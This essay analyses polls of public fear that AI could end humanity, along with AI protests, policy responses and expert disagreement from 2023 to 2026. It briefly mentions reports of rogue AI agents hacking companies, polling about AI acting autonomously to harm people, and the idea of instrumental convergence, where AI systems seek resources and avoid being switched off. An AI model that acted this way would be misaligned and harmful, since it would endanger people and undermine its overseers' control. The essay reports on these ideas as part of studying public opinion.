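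In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans on the Center for AI Safety's statement and also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was around 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent, according to Elsey and Moss. That median is higher than the 2 to 10 percent that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave for a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. But it would be unwise to take the public's number literally, because few people have practice estimating such chances, and some may say "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea.

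### Concern without worry

Elsey and Moss thought YouGov's question about concern was ambiguous, because respondents might take it to be about how likely extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel about it. They therefore asked separately how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Seventy-two percent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. That question covered every kind of harm from AI, so the share who worried a lot about extinction must have been smaller. Their survey is from April 2023, and daily worry may have grown since.

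Elsey and Moss also pointed out that respondents could understate their fear to avoid seeming unhinged, or overstate it to avoid seeming naive. To test this, they asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, since someone embarrassed by a belief may still report it in others. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13 percent, compared with the 9 percent who had said they believed it themselves. The data can't show whether some people were holding back or whether people are just bad at guessing what others believe.

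### Agreeing with whatever the pollster asks

As with the collider, some of the concern about AI may reflect a readiness to fear any catastrophe a pollster names. In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine ways humanity might end.

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
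| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

One person in ten was concerned about all nine threats. The 46 percent concerned about AI is less striking given that a quarter of Americans were concerned that aliens would wipe us out, though it is still much higher. Subtracting the alien figure from the AI figure would not show how many people really fear AI, because some people may sincerely worry about aliens, and people who agree too readily with survey questions may also have good reasons to fear AI.

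Answers in the same survey were also inconsistent. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race coming to an end, and only 43 percent were concerned. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end, so the general figure should be at least as high as the figure for any single cause. Instead, it was 23 points lower than the figure for nuclear weapons and three points lower than the figure for AI. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific, vivid event to be more likely than the broader category that contains it. Naming a cause seems to make people more afraid of extinction because they can picture it more easily.

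A later YouGov survey allows a similar check on AI. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked about AI a month later, 45 percent were concerned. The difference is within the margin of error, so naming AI may have added a few points or nothing.

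This result counts against the idea that the term "AI" itself frightens people into giving an alarming answer, but it does not show that they have thought carefully about the danger. In 2023, two-thirds of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons, which are also a technology, would end humanity. If people had considered the possible technologies before answering, far more than 41 percent should have been concerned. They may have thought of AI immediately, or just reacted to the idea of technology running out of control.

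Some changes in wording make little difference. In its first survey of April 2023, YouGov told 20,810 adults about an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking them about extinction. Critics complained that this might have biased the answers. For the second survey, YouGov moved the question about the letter to the end, added the eight other causes and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. The result was 46 percent both times. YouGov also gave randomly chosen groups one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, with arguments from one side, both sides or neither. Support for the pause was between 57 and 61 percent in all three.

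### Settled views or passing answers?

Survey totals can match even if people don't have settled opinions. If half the respondents changed their answers at random, those who became more worried would tend to cancel out those who became less worried. Asking the same people twice is a better test of whether their opinions are settled.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed a panel of Americans in February or March and again in June or July. It measured how strongly people's second answers were related to their first, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match in the pattern of answers). Expectations of AI's effect on the country scored 0.64, which makes them almost as stable as people's reports of how often they used AI (0.66). Most Americans therefore seem to have a real, if loose, attitude to AI in general.

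Attitudes to extinction may be much less stable. Annenberg did not ask about it, and people have more chances to form a view on whether AI is good for the country than on whether it will kill everyone. The 0.64 figure also covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took part both times, apparently because the rest were unsure in at least one survey. Elsey and Moss warned that some answers in their poll might be pseudo-opinions, another name for non-attitudes. More people probably lack a settled view than the 18 percent who told YouGov in 2026 that they were not sure.

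The share of Americans who choose the most alarmed answer varies less from poll to poll. It is usually about one in six, even though the answers differ in meaning. In 2023, 17 percent thought it very likely that AI would end humanity, and 18 or 19 percent were very concerned about it. In 2025 and 2026, YouGov found 16 and then 18 percent very concerned, and 17 percent chose "almost certain" in a *Politico* poll. Quinnipiac is the exception, with 38 percent very concerned. Some of the one in six may pick the end of any scale, but their share is a better estimate of firm belief than the larger totals, which include everyone who chose "somewhat" or "moderate".

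### Chatbot users were more afraid

In April 2023, 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. Age could explain part of the gap, since younger people tend to use AI more, and 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about this, compared with 30 percent of those over 65.

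We would expect the opposite from the affect heuristic, since people who like a technology usually see less risk in it. Heavy users do like AI more. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29 percent of them expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. The two surveys are three years apart, and the early users of 2023 may have been unusual. But together, the surveys suggest that a person can find AI useful and still believe that a more powerful version might end humanity.

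### Fear of harm is a different thing

Several recent polls that journalists cite alongside the extinction figures measure broader concerns, which people can hold without thinking about extinction. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That could include harms such as emptying someone's bank account. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64 percent think that AI is developing too fast.

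Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a poll respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch. He was mainly concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. A pollster could record him as worried about jobs or about extinction, depending on the question.

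People who worry that AI threatens human survival may fear how other people will use it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which was the greater concern, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 percent who were concerned about survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments. Advocates who warn mainly of AI taking control cannot claim all of them as supporters.

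### Polls that advocates paid for

Organisations that campaign on AI have commissioned some of the most quoted surveys. The AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion and advocates regulation, launched with a poll in which 76 percent of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. A respondent who trusts developers to include safeguards could agree with that statement and still expect no harm.

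Sponsorship is a reason to read a poll's question closely, but it doesn't make the result false. Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, got a figure only three points lower than the AI Policy Institute's because both asked what AI "could" threaten. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, uses one of the most demanding questions. It asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction" in the next hundred years and counts only those who mention AI, robots or computers unprompted.

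### What has changed since 2021

Wording can move a result by 30 points, so only repeated questions can show whether opinion has changed. Five sets of surveys repeat their questions closely enough to show this, although two of them are about AI in general.

| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race (US) | 46% in April 2023, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 | 45% in March–April 2026 |
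| YouGov: AI among the likeliest causes of extinction, from a list (Britain) | 7% in February 2022 | 17% in mid-2023 |
| Existential Risk Observatory: AI named unprompted among three causes (US) | About 7% in an early survey | 24% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (US) | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI will affect the country negatively (US) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |

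The clearest rise came between 2022 and 2023, when millions of people first used ChatGPT and AI companies' leaders began to warn publicly of extinction. The share of Britons who put AI among the most likely causes of human extinction more than doubled, while no other cause on the list gained. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that general concern about AI rose 14 points in one year, then stayed within two points of that level. YouGov first asked Americans about extinction in April 2023, after much of this rise had probably happened, which may be why its results have changed so little.

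The low point in that series, 37 percent in March 2025, may be partly chance. YouGov (2025) reported a rise of six points by June, but each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the true change could have been close to zero. The surveys were also not identical. In 2026 YouGov asked about extinction last, after questions on deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, though its 2023 experiments suggest that the order makes little difference. There is therefore no good evidence of a lasting change between spring 2023 and spring 2026 in the share of Americans who say they are concerned when asked.

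More people may now think of AI as a danger without being prompted. A rise from about 7 to 24 percent is too large to be sampling error, even though the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed only 300 people and the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. It recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and they may follow technology news more closely than most people. That would make the level too high but would not by itself produce a rise. The group describes the 24 percent as the share of the public who are "aware" of the risk, which isn't quite right, since someone could know about the risk and still put three other dangers first.

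There is much less evidence from other countries. In its early surveys, the Observatory found that 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI, slightly more than in the United States. In the German surveys of 2024, people rated how likely AI was to destroy humanity, but nobody has repeated those surveys. YouGov's more recent *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern has grown in Britain too, though the article is about AI's effects in general.

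American opinion may have shifted again in autumn 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. The September polls by *Politico* and Quinnipiac cannot show a change, because neither repeated an earlier question about extinction. YouGov's question is better evidence because it was also asked in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else has changed their mind, the national figure would rise by almost five points, to around half. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a survey from 18 to 21 September, also points to a recent increase.

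Other attitudes did not shift in the same way. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. What people heard about rogue agents over the summer does not seem to have changed how they felt about the AI they use themselves.

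## Does fear of AI turn into political pressure?

Fear of AI has put little visible pressure on politicians so far. When The Argument surveyed American voters in June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 percent of voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

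By subtraction, only about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. Roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with 5 or 6 percent of all other voters. Rounding could shift these shares by a few points, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make little difference to whether a person treats it as a voting issue. Most of those who ranked AI highly must have had another reason, perhaps their jobs.

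The Argument's headline said that the 25 percent "don't care", which goes too far. A voter who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, would count as not caring.

The extinction warnings of September 2026 did not make AI a leading issue in the midterm elections two months later. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. All other issues, including immigration and AI, shared the remaining three in ten. Many voters were thinking about the cost of living and government corruption, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

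*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an unsigned essay, cites a March 2026 Gallup survey of 16 national worries. Health care ranked first, and AI was not on the list. This is weak evidence of indifference to AI, because respondents could not rate a worry they were not asked about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is more useful. It reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), in which people ranked AI as less important than war, unemployment, climate change and mental health.

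In November's exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed having data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The pollsters raised the issue themselves, so the result shows what voters wanted but not how much they cared.

### How many people protest?

PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, was two people standing outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to Joseph Miller, who was one of them and now directs PauseAI UK (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In February 2026 the group joined others in a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus on AI. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines*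 (2026) remembered "thousands". The lower figure is probably closer, because organisers have little reason to undercount their own supporters and *One year of PauseAI UK* also gives around 300.

A larger march followed on 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* both report about 1,000 people, though both may have taken the number from PauseAI. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) report smaller crowds in the United States.

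| Date | Protest | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Foot |
| 28 February 2026 | March past AI company offices, London | About 300 | PauseAI |
| 17 September 2026 | Dreamforce technology conference, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's stock market debut, San Francisco | More than 100 | IBTimes UK |
| 21 November 2026 | March to Downing Street, London | About 1,000 | Mills |
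| 5 December 2026 | "March Against the Machines", London | Hundreds | Mills |

Miller describes the movement's growth as exponential, and PauseAI's London crowd roughly tripled between February and November. At that pace, a million people would march some time in 2031, but two marches are a poor basis for a forecast, and the second came after weeks of news about extinction.

Some people in these crowds came for reasons other than extinction. A speaker at the February march, quoted in Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, listed the marchers' concerns as "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity". Pull the Plug, which helped organise that march and the one in December, campaigns against the social harms of existing AI products. The December marchers also objected to data centres' energy use.

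Far more people will sign up than march. Foot reports that tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days of the September warnings, which coincided with stories of rogue AI agents hacking companies. Even if only 20,000 joined, and they included everyone who marched in November, 19 out of 20 of them did not march.

### Three explanations from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three features of human psychology stop extinction warnings from mobilising people. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death become anxious and protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. On this view, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, would catch people's attention but also put them off.

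People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months becomes about a thousand times larger in five years, but someone who expects it to keep growing by the amount it gained in the first six months would predict that it becomes only eleven times larger. Trippenbach and colleagues think this tendency makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself seem unrealistic.

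Their third explanation is that an AI takeover is unconnected to anything in a person's own life. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

The evidence for all three ideas comes from research on other subjects. The research on death includes studies of advertising and of conversations about cancer care, and the other two ideas come from general research on judgment and memory. Trippenbach and colleagues cite no experiment showing that any of the three weakens people's responses to warnings about AI.

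Search data and a survey offer evidence about which AI topics move people, but not why. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In October 2025, a survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four random messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

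This method only ranks the messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have come last and still made some people more willing to act than no message at all. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI. They therefore have an interest in finding what works, but no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to rank low.

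Some of the results count against the idea that thoughts of death put people off. Focus group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and those stories increased interest in the subject. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve mass death, did better than the extinction messages.

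Poor intuition for exponential growth may explain why people doubt that AI will become dangerous soon. It is less useful for explaining the 25 percent who already think extinction is likely. It could still matter if they think the danger is distant, as many respondents who expected extinction did in Elsey and Moss's American survey.

The lack of a personal connection is the explanation that fits the evidence best. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose it in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as already the two most exposed to AI. Opposition to local data centres also fits this explanation. But a personal connection does not always lead to political action. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, yet they rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up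 to them to retrain.

### Helplessness and shallow answers

People may also stay at home because they doubt that anything they do will matter. One extra person hardly changes the size of a march, and a successful campaign would protect people whether or not they marched. Respondents in the five-country survey tended to see AI as something that happens to them. People can avoid eating modified food by refusing it, but giving up a chatbot does not make them any safer from an AI takeover.

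But the same reasoning applies to climate change, and millions of people around the world joined climate protests in September 2019. A sense of helplessness may keep many people at home without preventing a movement. To find out how much helplessness matters for AI, researchers would need to measure it and then see who joins protests.

Some of the gap may exist only in the polls, because an answer made up on the spot wouldn't affect someone's vote. But shallow answers probably don't explain the whole gap. In most American polls, about one person in six picks the most alarmed answer available. If those people are firm believers, there are about eight of them for every person in the 2 percent who both expect extinction and rank AI in their top two. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys.

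Other voters may have thought about AI and still put something else first. Ruth, for example, supports a ban on superintelligent AI but worries more about paying next month's rent. She also can't express a view on AI through her vote if both candidates say the same thing about it, or nothing.

### Is extinction worse than a very large disaster?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought going from the second to the third was much worse than going from the first to the second, because extinction also means the loss of all future generations. He expected most people to disagree. In *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert (2018) explains how he and two Oxford colleagues set out to test that prediction.

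Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. In the main experiments, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. With eight billion people alive, the step from no catastrophe to the 80 percent catastrophe adds 6.4 billion deaths, and the step from there to extinction adds 1.6 billion. A person who counts only deaths should therefore think the first step is worse, while a person who also counts everyone who would never be born may think the second is worse. The researchers describe people who give the second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

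Fewer than a quarter of people found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. The share rose above 40 percent when the species was zebras, and to nearly half when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. It also rose when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. When participants read that humanity would otherwise go on to a far better future, about three quarters did. The researchers concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, which are enormous in both catastrophes.

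This may help explain why an extinction warning gets no special priority over warnings of war or a pandemic, but not why voters rank AI below the cost of living. Even someone who gives no weight to future generations has a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would kill them and everyone they know, and most participants thought that people should prevent extinction.

The findings suggest that advocates could make extinction seem worse by describing the good future it would destroy. AI companies already describe such a future, with cured diseases and plentiful wealth, but they use it to argue for building AI quickly.

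### Why the nuclear freeze filled the streets

Fear of annihilation has drawn large crowds before. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race, roughly a thousand times as many as came to PauseAI's largest march. They supported a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held a vote. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a freeze.

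The nuclear freeze movement grew large, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't face warnings of mass death. Its clear demand does not explain why it grew larger than PauseAI, because PauseAI also asks rival powers to stop where they are.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue in a footnote that nuclear war was not abstract in the early 1980s, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The pictures probably mattered more than the memories, at least in America, where most people under 40 had no memory of the war and no enemy had bombed a mainland city. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, succeeded in changing opinion. It may have kept concern alive, but ABC broadcast it in November 1983, well over a year after the New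 York rally.

Events also made nuclear war seem closer. Relations with the Soviet Union had broken down, President Reagan was expanding the American arsenal, and NATO planned to put new missiles in western Europe. Some American officials talked about surviving a nuclear war. The missile bases had known locations, so protesters could camp outside them. Data centres are the closest equivalent for AI, but most of their opponents seem to object for more ordinary reasons than the risk of extinction.

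The AI movement may simply be young. PauseAI has had to build most of its network since 2023, while the nuclear freeze campaign could recruit through existing churches, unions, doctors' groups and New England town meetings. The freeze campaigners also had decades of earlier protest to draw on, and their largest rally came 37 years after Hiroshima.

A person who wants to stop AI may have to give up something they use every day. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey, 85 percent of Americans who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles. Anti-nuclear marchers did not have to give up anything similar, because nuclear weapons gave most people nothing to use or enjoy, although many believed the weapons prevented war.

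A single comparison is not enough to rank these differences by importance. But the freeze movement shows that Americans may protest a danger that has not affected them personally, provided they can picture it.

### Does advocacy need a crowd?

A million people marched for a nuclear freeze but did not get one. Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles, but historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to it.

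Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public because they think well-connected groups decide policy when voters are not paying attention. They point to the success of cryptocurrency companies in American politics and to new political funds that aim to elect legislators who will not regulate AI. Technology companies can usually outspend AI safety groups.

A rule can survive without sustained public pressure. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified food, for example, have outlasted most of the public's attention to them. Winning a new rule is harder, and some advocates are trying to do it through private persuasion. ControlAI briefs lawmakers, and *One year of PauseAI UK* describes volunteers meeting members of the European Parliament after a talk by Brando Benifei, a leading architect of the EU's AI Act.

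### What followed the warnings of September 2026

A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI in the United States and pause the most advanced AI development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. SmarterArticles reports that they announced it on 3 September and formally unveiled it on 23 September. The warnings that followed AI researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September gave the bill more publicity but came too late to have prompted it. The bill had not become law by early December.

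On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

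The accord came 13 days after *Politico* published its poll on whether AI would destroy humanity, which is consistent with a response to public alarm. But it also came 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, with support from the heads of other leading companies. The White House may have been responding to the executives, to the stories about rogue agents or to something else. Trump dismissed the fear of extinction.

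The accord looks more like a deal between government and industry than a concession to voters. In the same *Politico* poll, 48 percent said AI was good enough already and developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to carry on. The companies promised auditors and safety teams, which fall well short of a pause. Public opinion might still have made some agreement more attractive to both sides, but proving that would take evidence from the negotiators.

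Britain has had the largest protests, but it still had no law specifically regulating AI in October 2026, according to a House of Commons Library report that CiudadCCS cites. The biggest march came a month later, so it is too early to call that march a failure.

Politicians sometimes act on opinions that voters have not yet voted on, because they expect trouble later. Jain draws a parallel with *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls showed that overturning it would be unpopular, but how badly Republicans would suffer became clear only after the court did so in 2022. The belief that AI could end humanity might become a voting issue just as suddenly after a serious accident. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis. Advocates would then need a crisis that changed how people vote but that governments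 could still recover from.

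## What happens when experts and leaders disagree about the danger?

Few people can judge for themselves whether AI might end humanity, so most rely on what experts and politicians tell them. Over three days in September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, two rival chief executives backed him, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Studies of earlier disputes suggest that many people would side with whichever leaders they already liked. Americans had begun to divide over AI in this way before Trump's remarks, but most voters in both parties still say safety should come first.

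### Following one's own side

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or other prominent person that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of these cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People first have to come across a message, which depends on how closely they follow politics. They then accept or reject it, and they tend to reject it if they know that it comes from the other side. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind first. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore

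P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept | receive)

Zaller found on several issues that moderately attentive people were the easiest to persuade. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Democratic senators start warning about AI. A Republican who ignores the news might have a 20 percent chance of hearing the warning and a 70 percent chance of accepting it if they do, without noticing which party it came from. That gives a 14 percent chance of a change of mind. A Republican who follows politics closely might have a 90 percent chance of hearing the warning but only a 10 percent chance of accepting it, which gives 9 percent. Someone in between, with chances of 60 and 40 percent, has a 24 percent chance of changing their mind.

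His best-known case is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties supported the war, the Americans who followed politics most closely supported it most, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still backed it. If opinion on AI follows the same course, the public will divide after the parties do, starting with the people who pay most attention.

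In a 2019 paper, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how far people will follow a leader. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same policies, so the researchers could tell some people that he supported the liberal version and others the conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever version they were told he supported. Those who knew least about politics were among the most likely to follow. This looks like the reverse of Zaller's result, but everyone in an experiment receives the message, including people who would normally miss it.

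Cues from political leaders have less influence when people know something about the subject. John Bullock found in 2011 that a description of what a health care policy would do affected opinions at least as much as knowing which party supported it. Few people know much about how an AI takeover might happen, so a president's view of it probably influences them more than his view of, say, petrol prices.

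People also take cues from leaders they dislike. In the late 1990s, nearly half of Republicans and Democrats alike told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two in five Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied news coverage from those years and found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common than those from Republicans and came before the public split. They argued that many Republicans were reacting against Democrats more than following sceptics in their own party. AI safety advocates who win over one party's politicians may therefore lose some of the other party's voters.

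### Does agreement among experts change minds?

Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that beliefs about expert agreement act as a "gateway" to other beliefs. In their model, someone who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree becomes surer that the climate is changing, that people are causing it and that it is worrying. Those beliefs then increase support for action. They tested this with 1,104 Americans, some of whom saw a message saying that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Those people raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 points on average, but their other beliefs moved by only a few points on a 100-point scale.

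Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data in 2017 and called the gateway an illusion. People who had read the message were hardly more supportive of climate action than those who had not, and Kahan argued that the correlations between the beliefs did not show that one caused the next. Van der Linden's team replied that the model predicts a small, indirect effect, and reported the same pattern in a replication with more than 6,000 people. A 27-country test published in 2024 partly supported both sides. Consensus messages slightly strengthened belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action. This resembles the results for modified food, where people changed their view of scientists much more than their view of the food.

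In another study, published in 2011, Kahan and two colleagues reported that people were more willing to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's conclusion suited their own outlook. This problem is more serious for AI than for climate change, where there is at least an obvious profession to ask. On AI, one person may think the experts are the engineers who build it, while another may prefer economists, linguists or professional forecasters, who give different answers.

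### Conflict and uncertainty

The psychologist Michael Smithson reported in 1999 that people prefer advisers who agree on a vague answer to advisers who give precise but conflicting ones, even when the information is equivalent, and that they trust the conflicting advisers less. For example, two advisers might both tell Ruth that the chance of extinction from AI is somewhere between zero and 10 percent. Two others might disagree, one saying zero and the other 10 percent, so that at least one of them must be wrong. Ruth has about as much reason to be unsure in either case, but she will probably find the disagreement harder to accept.

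Smithson's participants were judging imaginary cases with nothing at stake. In 2011, Laure Cabantous and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they asked American insurers to set premiums. The insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when they knew it. For floods and hurricanes they charged most when experts disagreed, but for fires they charged most when experts agreed on a vague range. Insurers who dislike uncertainty can raise the price, while voters who dislike it may decide to be careful, or may conclude that nobody knows anything and stop listening.

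News reports usually present expert opinion as a conflict by quoting one person from each side. Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that this can mislead people even when they have the correct numbers. His participants saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which the economists nearly all agreed from issues on which they were divided.

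Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) asked members of the public why experts disagree. People often blame bias or incompetence, even though competent and honest experts can reach different conclusions because the world is complicated and partly random. In the dispute over AI, almost every prominent participant has given the public some reason to suspect bias.

### How far do AI experts disagree?

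In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The estimates varied with the wording of the question. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. A different group was asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second danger is only part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Members of the public made the same mistake when YouGov asked them about extinction in general and then about particular causes. Experts have better reasons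 for their answers, but they also lack practice at estimating the probability of an unprecedented event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, from 2026, found median estimates of 2 to 10 percent. Those estimates were for a catastrophe short of extinction, so the two surveys don't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2023.

Campaigners have sometimes presented such figures as a consensus. In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run a non-profit that criticises technology companies, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from a failure to control AI. The claim rested on one survey question from 2022 that fewer than 200 people had answered. Even when the number is accurate, it shows that AI researchers are divided, whereas physicists agreed that the collider was safe.

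Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about the danger, and reported the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

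Field suggested that better explanations might reduce the disagreement. Ignorance could make a researcher complacent, but a researcher who finds the subject far-fetched also has little reason to read about it. Some well-informed people remain sceptical. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists, half of them worried about AI and half not. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had moved much. Much of their dispute was about how soon the danger would come, since over the next thousand years the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the worried group gave 40 percent.

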